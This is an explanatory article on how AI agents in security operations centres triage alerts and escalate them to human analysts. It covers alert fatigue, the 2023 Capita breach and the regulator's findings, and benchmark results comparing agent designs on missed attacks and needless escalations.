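# How AI agents should hand security alerts to human analysts

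## How an alert reaches an analyst, and where an AI agent comes in

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others pay an outside company to provide one. The team's daily work starts from alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern. Someone has to find out whether an attack caused each alert. Systems built on language models now do part of that work, so a SOC that uses them has to decide when the system should call on a person and what that person needs to see.

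### From the detection rule to the first analyst

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study based on interviews with 21 practitioners in seven SOCs, includes an analyst's account of a detection rule that fires whenever a company sells a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. DROP TABLE is also a command in SQL, a database language, that deletes a table of data. Attackers type such commands into web forms in the hope that the database will run them, so detection tools have a rule that matches those words in network traffic. The SOC could not switch the rule off, despite the false alarms, because it is also meant to catch real attacks.

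The alert goes first to the SIEM (security information and event management), the central system for logs and alerts. The SIEM collects records from firewalls, servers, antivirus programs and other tools, converts them to a common format, and applies correlation rules that join several events into one alert. For example, a match on "drop table" is weak evidence of an attack by itself, but much stronger evidence if a large transfer out of the database server follows a minute later. The SIEM then ranks the alerts and shows them to the analysts on a dashboard.

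Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes these tiers, based on interviews with 18 analysts and managers. Tier 1 takes the first look at an alert, known as triage, and either closes it or passes it on. Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 passes on, works out which systems the attack has reached, and may block traffic or disable an account. Tier 3, where it exists, hunts for attacks that set off no alert and tests the organisation's defences. Smaller teams often have no tiers and expect everyone to handle a case from start to finish.

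For a long time, what a Tier 1 analyst looked up depended on the analyst. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen checks in four stages, worked out with senior staff of a commercial SOC in Eindhoven. The analyst begins with the rule itself: how specific it is, how old it is, and whether the machine belongs to the network that the SOC has agreed to watch. The second stage covers other alerts, both earlier firings of the same rule and anything else that fired around the same time. In the third, the analyst checks the context, which includes the related logs, the content of the traffic, what the target machine is for, and whether it began to behave differently afterwards. Last, the analyst looks for evidence of an attack, which includes finding out who is at the other end of the connection. Public sources record the reputation of many internet addresses,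 and a suspected attacker often turns out to be a known scanning service or a software update. The senior staff estimated about ten minutes per alert. For the side table, the second stage would probably be enough, since the rule has fired on every earlier sale.

Kersten and colleagues then tested the list on ten junior analysts, all interns at one SOC, five of whom had training in it. Both groups judged 94.6% of the alerts that deserved closing correctly. On alerts that deserved escalation, the trained group got 39 of 44 judgements right and the untrained group 29 of 44. The test was small, and the two groups joined the SOC at different times. Still, the untrained group's miss rate of about one in three is a useful comparison when judging an agent by its misses.

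Analysts can also reach a correct verdict without giving a usable explanation. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of a working SOC real alerts from their own queue and asked whether each one pointed to an actual security problem, and why. The employees gave the right verdict in 83% of cases but rarely a correct justification. A Tier 2 analyst who receives such a case has a verdict that is probably right but little to check it with.

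### Why most alerts come to nothing

One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues put the share of false positives at 99%. When asked what they meant by the term, interviewees turned out to use it for more than one kind of alert. Strictly, a false positive is benign activity that the tool judged malicious. But most of the alerts behind that 99% were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule matched exactly what its author wrote it to match and the activity was legitimate in that organisation. For example, rules that flag outdated versions of Java fire constantly, and correctly, at companies that run old Java on purpose.

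Much of the information that shows an alert's trigger was benign is outside the alert, such as who owns the machine, what it does, and what has changed recently. One SOC investigated heavy traffic from its client to another firm until somebody discovered that the client had just bought that firm. Another was alarmed when a network went silent on a Friday, then remembered that the client's working week differed from the European one. A third saw a flood of ICMP traffic, the small messages network devices use to test whether others respond. The networking team at the next desks couldn't explain it, because someone had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

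Yang, Chen and colleagues measured this in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and at least another 27% were attack attempts that failed. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The proportions will differ elsewhere, because this research network is unusually open to outsiders and the count leaves out alerts from the computers themselves. Benign triggers were the largest group, but their share was well below what the interviews would suggest.

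A security operations centre with nine staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, even the lower figure would occupy 500 people for an eight-hour shift. Analysts don't spend that long on every alert, and since 2020 the centre has automatically blocked the addresses behind some of them.

Better detection alone will not solve the problem, because so few alerts are real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is the share of alerts that turn out to be real attacks. Suppose the base rate is 0.01%, so that ten of every 100,000 alerts are real. A classifier that catches 99% of the real alerts and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would flag about ten real alerts and about 1,000 benign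 ones. Only about one in a hundred flagged alerts would be a real attack.

Somewhat surprisingly, none of the 18 people whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed called false positives a major problem. Five worried about the volume of unfiltered alerts, but the most common complaint was poor visibility, meaning that analysts did not know which devices were on the network or how they connected. Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain this result, and the distinction between a tool's error and a benign trigger explains some of it. An analyst may not blame a rule that works as it should, but still has to find out that somebody bought a company or installed a scanner, and poor visibility slows that work.

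### What an agent does that a script does not

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. A playbook is a written procedure for one type of alert, and software can run many of its steps without a person. For the side table, a script might fetch the reputation of the buyer's address, add the name of the server, and attach both to the alert. It would do the same for every later sale. Kersten and colleagues describe SOCs where the playbook is so strict that analysts also work almost mechanically.

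An agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses its own searches and tool calls while it investigates. Given the same alert, it might see that the matched text came from the product field of an order, look up the product, check the database log for a deleted table, find none, and return the verdict "benign". If the log had shown a deletion, the agent would have chosen a different next search. Nobody writes these steps in advance, which appeals to a SOC whose alerts do not fit its playbooks, but it also means nobody knows in advance which checks the agent will leave out.

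An agent can only search what somebody has recorded. If no log or change register mentions the new security tool, no number of searches will explain the ICMP traffic, and the agent has to call on a person. Any message by which it does so is a request for help, and there are three kinds:

- A *question* asks for one missing fact, after which the agent continues its investigation. "Did anyone install a new network scanner this week?"
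- An *escalation* passes the whole alert to an analyst, who takes over the decision. "The database log stops at 02:14, so it is unclear whether the command ran. Please take over."
- An *approval request* asks permission for a specific action. "Isolate this laptop from the network? It is contacting a known malware server."

Questions, escalations and approval requests take very different amounts of an analyst's time. The right colleague can answer a question in a minute, whereas an escalation may take the rest of the morning. If an agent escalates when it lacks only one fact, an analyst repeats an investigation that was nearly finished. An approval request needs only a yes or no, but the person who says yes is responsible for the consequences. Human analysts also have limited authority. At outsourced SOCs, they often aren't allowed to shut anything down and can only notify the client.

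### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response when people face many alerts, most of them false. Alahmadi and colleagues call it alarm burnout and say it ends in desensitisation, where analysts stop believing the alerts. Volume was only part of the cause. Their interviewees also lost respect for tools that didn't show why an alert had fired, because they had to go back to the raw data each time to find out.

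Ndichu and colleagues propose to measure fatigue by the share of benign alerts that analysts judge malicious, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. A SOC has a fatigue problem when any of these exceeds the limit it has set. The first measure is an odd choice, since a tired analyst is at least as likely to make the opposite error and close a real attack. According to the same survey, overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity, and rely on the tool's own score, which suggests they are prone to missing real attacks.

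The American retailer Target is the standard cautionary example. In 2013 its new malware detector, part of a $1.6 million purchase, raised an alert about software that was stealing customers' card data. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where no one acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that the team had little faith in the tool, while Kokulu and colleagues say only that the reasons are unknown. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Many SOCs turn off automatic responses because they fear that a response to a false alarm will interrupt the business.

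Automation bias, which is close to the opposite failing, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including failing to look where the machine reports nothing. Psychologists long treated these as separate phenomena, calling the first automation bias and the second complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model centred on attention. The distinction is still useful for seeing where an analyst can go wrong. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) separates incorrect advice from missing advice. In a SOC, incorrect advice is an agent's wrong verdict that an analyst approves. Missing advice occurs when the agent closes the alert for a real attack without notifying anyone, so no analyst opens it.

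A SOC that tries to reduce one of these dangers tends to increase the other. Suppose an agent investigates 1,000 alerts a day and escalates one in ten. At ten minutes each, the 100 escalations take nearly 17 hours of analysts' time, and most of them will be benign. If the agent escalates only one in a hundred, the work falls to under two hours, but the agent closes 990 alerts that no person has seen. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports from interviews with 25 SOC practitioners that as people delegate more to language models, they worry less about false positives and more about false negatives, the attacks judged benign.

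Sending analysts a large number of requests doesn't make an agent safe. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An analyst with a full queue is in much the same position, so an agent that asks about everything may get approvals that nobody has thought about. Human analysts are also tempted to over-report. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts at outsourced SOCs are afraid *not* to raise an alert with the client, so they raise a great many.

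### How widely SOCs use AI in 2026

Only two of the 20 practitioners who answered Alahmadi and colleagues' questionnaire used tools based on machine learning. In the 2026 AI survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 78% of 536 IT and security professionals reported actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from about half the year before, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*. That figure covers all kinds of security work, from sorting logs to writing reports, so it is weak evidence of how many SOCs let an agent investigate alerts.

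*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), a survey by Dropzone AI, addresses that question more directly. It reports that 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations and that 55% of alerts are never investigated. Dropzone sells AI agents to SOCs and benefits from both findings, so the figures are better treated as rough indications.

Security teams have adopted AI faster than they have come to trust it. In the SANS survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, and two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year. Respondents were fairly comfortable with AI classifying threats, but much less comfortable with it confirming whether an attack is real.

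## The Capita breach of 2023: an alert that was raised and not acted on in time

Capita is a British outsourcing company that had about 43,000 employees in 2023. It works for government departments and private firms, and one of its subsidiaries administers more than 600 pension schemes. In March 2023, attackers got into its network and stole the records of 6.6 million people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £14 million in October 2025. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) traces one alert from when the detection tool raised it until someone isolated the infected laptop 58 hours later.

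An ordinary detection tool raised the alert, with no AI agent involved, and the problem was mostly in how Capita handled it. The case can therefore show what an organisation needs to do when it receives an alert, but not how well an agent would have investigated this one.

### From the download to the ransomware

On the morning of 22 March 2023, a malicious JavaScript file got onto an employee's laptop, most likely from a web page. The attacker used it to download two more programs, QakBot and Cobalt Strike. QakBot began as a tool for stealing banking details and now often delivers other malware. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for simulating attacks, but real attackers use it to control machines remotely.

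Capita ran endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers for malicious behaviour. It flagged the file within eight minutes, sent an alert to the SIEM and opened a task for the SOC. The alert was P2 ("high"), the second of four priority levels. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour.

| Date and time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
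| 22 March, 07:52 | The laptop downloads the malicious file | 8 minutes before |
| 22 March, 08:00 | The EDR tool raises a P2 alert | – |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | The SOC receives a further alert, for a missed response target | about 50 minutes |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a domain administrator account | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 23 March, 13:06 | The EDR tool detects QakBot collecting passwords from the laptop's browsers | 29 hours |
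| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the laptop | 58 hours 7 minutes |
| 28 March | Staff notice suspicious activity on three devices and take them offline | 6 days |
| 29 March, 09:22 | Capita starts its major incident process | 7 days |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out | 7 days |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker starts deploying ransomware, which encrypts files | nearly 9 days |

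The login at 12:21 did the most damage because it used a domain administrator account, which can add users, change passwords and set the rules for all the computers in one part of the network. The ICO thinks the attacker probably found a hash (a scrambled form) of the account's password in a computer's memory. Windows leaves such traces on machines where an account has logged in, which is one reason Microsoft and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advise companies to keep their most powerful accounts off ordinary machines. Capita had not done this, although penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points, had found the gap in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023.

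By the time the SOC isolated the laptop, the attacker had held the administrator account for almost 54 hours and no longer needed the laptop. By 31 March they had got into at least eight of Capita's domains, stolen about 975 gigabytes of data, and tried to put ransomware on more than 1,000 machines. They also reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts, which locked Capita's staff out of their own systems.

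### What the regulator found, and what Capita replied

Capita's SOC often had only one analyst on shift. The ICO considers three typical for a company of that size, and cites industry estimates of three to five for a SOC that handles around 200 alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, as the senior staff in Eindhoven estimated, 200 alerts would take about 33 hours, but one analyst per shift provides at most 24 hours of work a day. The published notice omits Capita's daily alert count, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for its SOC.

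The delay in March was part of a wider problem. The SOC missed its targets at every priority level in the six months before the attack and the six months after it. From November 2022 to March 2023, it met its one-hour target for between 19% and 29% of P2 alerts each month. Senior managers knew about the problem. They had received a case for more funding in September 2022, and the company approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack.

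Capita replied that the SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than usual, but the ICO concluded that the surge did not explain the delay. Capita's claim was partly true, since the daily number of P2 alerts in the first three weeks of March was double the average. But the SOC had done worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts, and it had no P1 alerts open on 22 March that could have drawn the analyst away.

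Capita also objected that its targets were internal and deliberately ambitious, and that the ICO had overstepped its remit by judging them. The ICO looked up the published targets of 16 other SOC services. For comparable alerts, they ranged from 15 minutes to four hours, with an average of just over one hour. Even a four-hour target would have expired 21 minutes before the attacker used the administrator account, so the objection would not have helped Capita much.

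The ICO found that, on the balance of probabilities, a response within one hour, or at the very least within four, would have confined the attack to a single device. The finding rests mainly on the timing and is much more convincing for one hour than for four, because an analyst who opened the alert at noon would have had only 21 minutes to understand it and disconnect the laptop. Other attackers may move faster. The ICO cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers need an average of one hour and 58 minutes to move from the first machine to another.

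Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. By then it had more than doubled its number of SOC analysts, set up a call centre for the people affected, and offered them a year of credit monitoring. The ICO counted the call centre and the monitoring in Capita's favour, but treated most of the security improvements as no more than it would expect. The ICO first proposed fines totalling £45 million. The final £14 million also reflects the settlement, Capita's finances, and both fines falling on the same corporate group. Part of the penalty is for failing to separate administrator accounts, not just for the late response. In the summer of 2023, Capita estimated that the attack could cost it up to £25 million before any fine, according to The Independent.

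### Where the handoff failed

Passing an alert to a person can fail at four points. The tools may not detect the attack, or the alert may not reach anyone who has time to deal with it. The person who receives it may not realise how urgent it is, or may lack the authority or means to act.

Detection worked well on the laptop but less well afterwards. Capita sent records about its privileged accounts to the SIEM, yet the ICO mentions no alert for the administrator login at 12:21. The first suspicious activity it lists on other devices dates from 28 March, six days into the attack.

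The clearest failure was that the alert did not reach someone with time to act on it. It entered the SOC's queue within minutes, but the SOC was late with about three out of four P2 alerts that month. The reminder at about 08:50 went to the same SOC, which had not yet dealt with the first alert. A reminder to a manager or another team would at least have reached someone who was not already behind. Several shifts must have changed during the 58 hours, and the ICO does not describe what the analysts told each other at handover. An agent's escalation would have joined the same queue. A clearer message than the EDR tool's alert might have saved the analyst a few minutes of reading, but only after the analyst had opened it.

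It is harder to tell whether anyone misjudged the urgency, because the ICO does not establish when an analyst first read the alert. The ICO considers the alert's wording clear enough. It contained the phrases "Threat Alert – High", "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", gave the laptop's network address, and pointed to the playbook for handling the alert, which Capita called a runbook. But "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation" are standard categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so an analyst who sees them every day may find them less urgent than a regulator reviewing the breach afterwards.

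Capita told the ICO that it had not connected the file with QakBot at the time, and that it escalated the alert on 24 March because of "credential dumping", the theft of stored passwords. If that is what the EDR tool detected on 23 March, the laptop stayed on the network for 29 hours after the detection. A backlog could have caused that delay, or an analyst could have underestimated the danger. It is not clear from the notice which of these happened, or whether alert fatigue played a part.

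The ICO also criticises the alert's priority. In its view, a correctly configured EDR tool would have raised the alert to P1 when it recognised QakBot and Cobalt Strike. It would then have been the only open P1 alert, so the analyst might well have taken it first. But in the ICO's timeline, QakBot was first identified on 23 March, a day after the attacker had obtained the administrator account, and the SOC was also missing its targets for P1 alerts.

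When the SOC did respond, it seems to have treated the alert as a problem with one laptop. It isolated the machine and advised the employee and their line manager to run a virus scan and change passwords. On 28 March, after a clean scan, it let the laptop back onto the network. Staff noticed suspicious activity on three devices the same day. The runbook required the analyst to find out how far the attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone had checked the rest of the network.

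Capita's accounts conflict on authority to act. In its 2025 reply to the proposed fine, the company said that the EDR tool had stopped the malicious process immediately. It also said that the SOC could not at the time take the laptop off the network straight away, so it raised a ticket to have it removed. Capita's 2024 answers had not mentioned the automatic stop, even though the ICO had asked what preventive action it took. The ICO found no clear sign of the stop in the incident log either, though its press statement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), refers to "some immediate automated action". In any case, the process had run long enough for the attacker to download both programs.

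The ticket matters more than the automatic stop, but the ICO does not say when the SOC raised it. If it was on the morning of 22 March, somebody had read the alert, seen that the laptop had to come off the network, and waited two days for that to happen. A second handoff, from the SOC to whoever could disconnect the laptop, would then have failed as well. If the SOC raised the ticket only on 24 March, the alert had probably sat unread, and a lack of authority to disconnect the laptop made little difference.

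The obstacle may also have been a setting or a permission. The EDR tool's manufacturer advertises in its data sheet that analysts can contain a threat with a single click, and the ICO believes that Capita could have dealt with the attack using the tools it had. If the laptop had been isolated automatically, without waiting for approval, no ticket would have been needed. According to the ICO, the SOC itself issued the isolation command on 24 March. That is hard to reconcile with Capita's claim about 22 March, unless somebody had changed the SOC's access in the meantime.

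## When an agent should escalate: a benchmark of 1,247 alerts

An agent can fail a SOC by closing the alert for a real attack or by adding too many benign alerts to a queue like Capita's. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, counted both errors on the same set of alerts for five common ways of running an agent and for their own design.

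### The test

Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, uses a public set of logs from staged attacks on company networks. The people who recorded the logs also labeled the events that belonged to the attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of these logs, in their original order, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM whose detection rules raised alerts much as they would have at the time. An alert counts as an attack alert if it matches a labeled event, and as benign otherwise. The agents could search the replayed logs but could not see the labels.

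The sample has 225 attack alerts and 1,022 benign ones. Almost all the attack alerts come from an early stage, when the attacker was still looking for a way in. Of these, 126 come from directory enumeration (trying one web address after another to find hidden pages), 94 from a scan of a WordPress site for known weaknesses, and three from a scan for running services. The other two attack alerts come from the attacker's use of the sudo command to gain administrator rights. The benign alerts are mostly successful mailbox logins, generic notices from the intrusion detection system, and the opening messages of encrypted connections.

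Each investigation starts with one alert. The agent can look up other alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an IP address or user name through the logs, count events, and look for unusual patterns. It decides what to search for and when to stop, then escalates or closes the alert and gives its reasons. All five methods ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

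| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Benign alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
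| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then revises it | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Some of these counts are not in the paper but follow from its published rates. The simplest method, Direct-Prompt, did best. CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts.

The evidence for escalating was available for most attack alerts, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one of the five methods. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would reduce the misses to 26, but it would also send analysts 143 benign alerts.

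### Why the agents closed real attacks

Across all 6,235 investigations, the clearest pattern is that agents closed attack alerts far more often when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80% and 27.6%. An empty result shows only that one search, with one set of terms and one time window, matched nothing, but the agents tended to treat it as proof that nothing had happened.

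Across the five methods, the agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records. Of these, 211 (18%) were attack alerts, the same share as in the whole sample, so the lack of records was almost no evidence that an alert wasn't an attack. Counting only correct verdicts still makes this practice look good, because the other 937 closures were correct.

Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, while CoVe withdrew many correct escalations. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only reread the same evidence and its own earlier reasoning.

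The agents also put no more work into closing an alert than into escalating it. An analyst can correct a mistaken escalation in a few minutes, but nobody may ever look at a mistaken closure again, so closures deserve the more thorough investigation. Yet the average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. With four of the five methods, fewer searches returned results before a closure than before an escalation. Part of that gap may be because an attack leaves more records to find than an ordinary login does.

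### AIDA's four roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to prevent these errors. It divides the investigation among four components, which share a record called the Investigation Ledger. The components can add entries to the ledger but never change or delete them. An alert passes through them as follows:

1. The *Strategist*, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches, one at a time. It then has to commit to a verdict, cite the ledger entries that support it, and state how confident it is.
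2. The *Executor* runs each search as the Strategist requests it. This is ordinary software with no language model. It notes in the ledger whether the search found records, found none, or failed to run.
3. The *Adversary*, a language model, reviews the verdict. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a specific piece of evidence is missing, but it cannot search for anything itself.
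4. The *Judge*, also a language model, weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It either decides the case or sends it back to the Strategist with a note of what to look for. After the third round it must decide.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing.

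One of the benign alerts reported a mailbox login by the user rebecca.blake. The Strategist found seven logins from the same address in three minutes, concluded that only a script would behave like that, and called it an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that all seven logins had succeeded and had come from inside the company network, as happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The Judge agreed and closed the alert.

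On the 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated twelve benign ones. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the share that needed escalation. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and always found at least one record before deciding on an attack alert. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

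It is less clear which part of AIDA accounts for its advantage over the five earlier methods. On a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attack alerts, the researchers also ran the Strategist and Executor without the other two roles. This version caught 50 attack alerts, the same number as the complete system, but escalated five benign alerts instead of one. Most of the advantage was therefore present before any role challenged the verdict. The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of it. They tell the model that closing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, that it should try other search terms when it finds nothing, and that a lack of matching events does not make an alert benign. Giving ReAct the same instructions would have helped settle the question, but the paper reports no such test.

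The Adversary and the Judge mainly kept benign alerts from reaching analysts. In the main run, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a benign alert that the Strategist had decided to escalate. Without those reversals, AIDA would have escalated 43 benign alerts instead of 12. The Judge never sent a case back for more evidence in that run, so the extra rounds contributed nothing to the result.

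Results varied widely by model. On the same 300 alerts, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that a SOC can run on its own hardware, matched GPT-4.1's totals, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B caught only five of the 54 attack alerts.

### How far the results carry

Two detection rules, both of which respond to errors from a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A SOC that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have beaten AIDA without using a language model. This approach would fail on most real websites, where ordinary visitors also cause such errors. The sample contains no harmless web errors, so the benchmark didn't test whether AIDA can distinguish them from errors caused by a scan.

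AIDA did worst on the rare types of attack alert, missing all three for the service scan and one of the two for the sudo command. Five alerts are too few to calculate a rate from, but the sudo miss matters because gaining administrator rights is a more serious step than looking for hidden web pages. Three of AIDA's seven misses were probably unavoidable from the alert alone, because their log lines differed from benign ones only in the time and a process number.

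The miss rate is also per alert, not per attack. All 225 attack alerts belong to one campaign, and a SOC needs to notice only one of them in time. But AIDA would have sent analysts 218 separate escalations about the same intruder, which a working system would have to group.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second scenario, with 337 alerts and a different mix of attacks. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two benign ones. This is encouraging, but both scenarios come from the same family of recordings. No analysts took part in either test, so the results don't show whether the ledger would help a person who receives an escalation.

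### From the benchmark to a working day

Attack alerts make up 18% of the benchmark but a far smaller share of the alerts in a working SOC. The base-rate problem that Axelsson described in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) therefore applies to agents too, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them attack alerts, and AIDA makes errors at the same rates as in the benchmark:

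- Of the 9,990 benign alerts, it escalates 12 in every 1,022, or about 117.
- Of the ten attack alerts, it escalates 218 in every 225, or 9.7 on average.
- Analysts receive about 127 escalations, of which 7.6% are real.
- At ten minutes each, the escalations take about 21 hours.

In the benchmark, 95% of AIDA's escalations were real, but here only one in thirteen is, even though the agent is no worse. Twenty-one hours is nearly all the time available from one analyst position staffed around the clock. The estimate of benign escalations is also rough because it is based on only twelve errors. Given chance variation alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 200 a day.

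Direct-Prompt would send analysts only about 16 alerts a day, but would close four of the ten attack alerts. AIDA would catch nearly four more attack alerts but would require more than 18 extra hours of review.

Another benchmark suggests that benign escalations could be much more common. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an investigation agent they had built at Amazon Web Services. They took 129 incident patterns from the company's internal records, replayed 794 variations of them in cloud environments, and had security engineers determine the correct answers. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, about the same share as AIDA, but escalated 85 of 319 benign cases, or 27%. At that rate, the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would face about 2,670 escalations and 445 hours of review.

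That is probably too pessimistic, because Begimher and colleagues made their benign cases look suspicious on purpose, whereas most benign alerts in ALERT-BENCH are routine. Their figures by attack type add up to about 100 benign escalations, not 85, so the rate itself is uncertain. They compare the agent with experienced analysts, who they say catch 85–90% of attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. But those numbers come from SOC operating data, and the analysts did not review the same cases as the agent.

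### When an escalation is worth an analyst's time

Whether 127 escalations a day is too many depends on what they prevent. For a single alert, let *p* be the chance that it is a real attack, and *d* the chance that the analyst who reviews it would catch the attack in time. If the agent closes the alert, the expected cost is:

*p* × cost of a miss

If it escalates, the SOC pays for the review and still suffers the loss when the analyst fails to catch the attack:

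cost of review + *p* × (1 − *d*) × cost of a miss

Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. The agent should escalate when

*p* × *d* × cost of a miss > cost of review.

The left side is the loss the review is expected to prevent. If a missed attack costs as much as 1,000 reviews and analysts catch nine attacks in ten, escalation is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 in 900, or about 0.11%. A serious breach would cost more, so the threshold would be lower still.

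*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a similar rule. Its threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a miss. In the paper's tests, a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A ratio of ten to one seems much too low for a SOC, since at ten minutes per review it equates a missed attack with 100 minutes of work. The formula also leaves out *d*, which amounts to assuming that analysts catch every escalated attack.

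Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule under which the system also escalates highly uncertain alerts that fall below the threshold. They define an alert as highly uncertain when its probability of being malicious is between 45% and 55%. These probabilities are all far above the 9% threshold, so at these costs the safety rule never changes a decision.

An agent has to estimate *p* before it can use such a rule, and its stated confidence is a poor substitute. AIDA's Strategist, for example, reported 95% confidence about the mailbox logins. A SOC would have to compare the agent's past estimates with the results of later investigations and adjust new estimates accordingly. How to show confidence to analysts is a separate problem that has been studied in experiments.

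*d* is not fixed either, because it depends on how much else the agent escalates. Suppose the SOC always has one analyst on shift, and 144 escalations can be opened a day. They are opened in no particular order, and any beyond 144 are never opened. The analyst recognises 89% of the real attacks they open, like the trained juniors in the Eindhoven study. Suppose also that an agent with a lower threshold than AIDA escalates all ten attack alerts, instead of AIDA's 9.7.

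| Escalations a day | Share the analyst opens | *d* | Attack alerts caught, of 10 | Lowest *p* worth escalating, if a miss costs 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 100% | 0.89 | 8.6 | 0.11% |
| 250 | 58% | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.20% |
| 500 | 29% | 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.39% |

The agent that escalates 500 alerts overlooks nothing, but the SOC catches less than a third as many attacks as it does with 127 escalations. In practice, analysts would get to many of the remaining alerts a day or two later, though a delay like that was too long at Capita.

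Sorting the queue would reduce the effect, because the alerts least likely to be real attacks would be at the bottom. Ndichu and colleagues list a method that chooses the best alerts to review in a fixed amount of analyst time, though its inventors tested it only on a simulated queue. Sorting depends on good scores. Capita's alert had the same "high" priority as many others, and an agent that is 95% sure a false alarm is a real attack will put it near the top.

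A long queue of mostly benign alerts probably also makes analysts worse at recognising a real attack when they open the alert for it. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) used an email task to study the "prevalence effect", in which people miss rare signals more often than rarity alone would explain. Their accuracy falls as the share of real signals approaches zero. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises earlier research on alarms in general, which found that people respond more slowly to unreliable alarms because they stop to verify them. If they have too little information to do that, they tend to go along with every alarm or ignore them all. *Cry Wolf* (2020) noted that few experiments had measured such effects on security analysts, so their size in a SOC is uncertain.

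A well-tuned agent counteracts the prevalence effect by raising the share of real alerts among those analysts see. In the example, one alert in 1,000 is real before AIDA's screening and one escalation in thirteen afterwards. With 500 escalations a day, one escalation in 50 is real.
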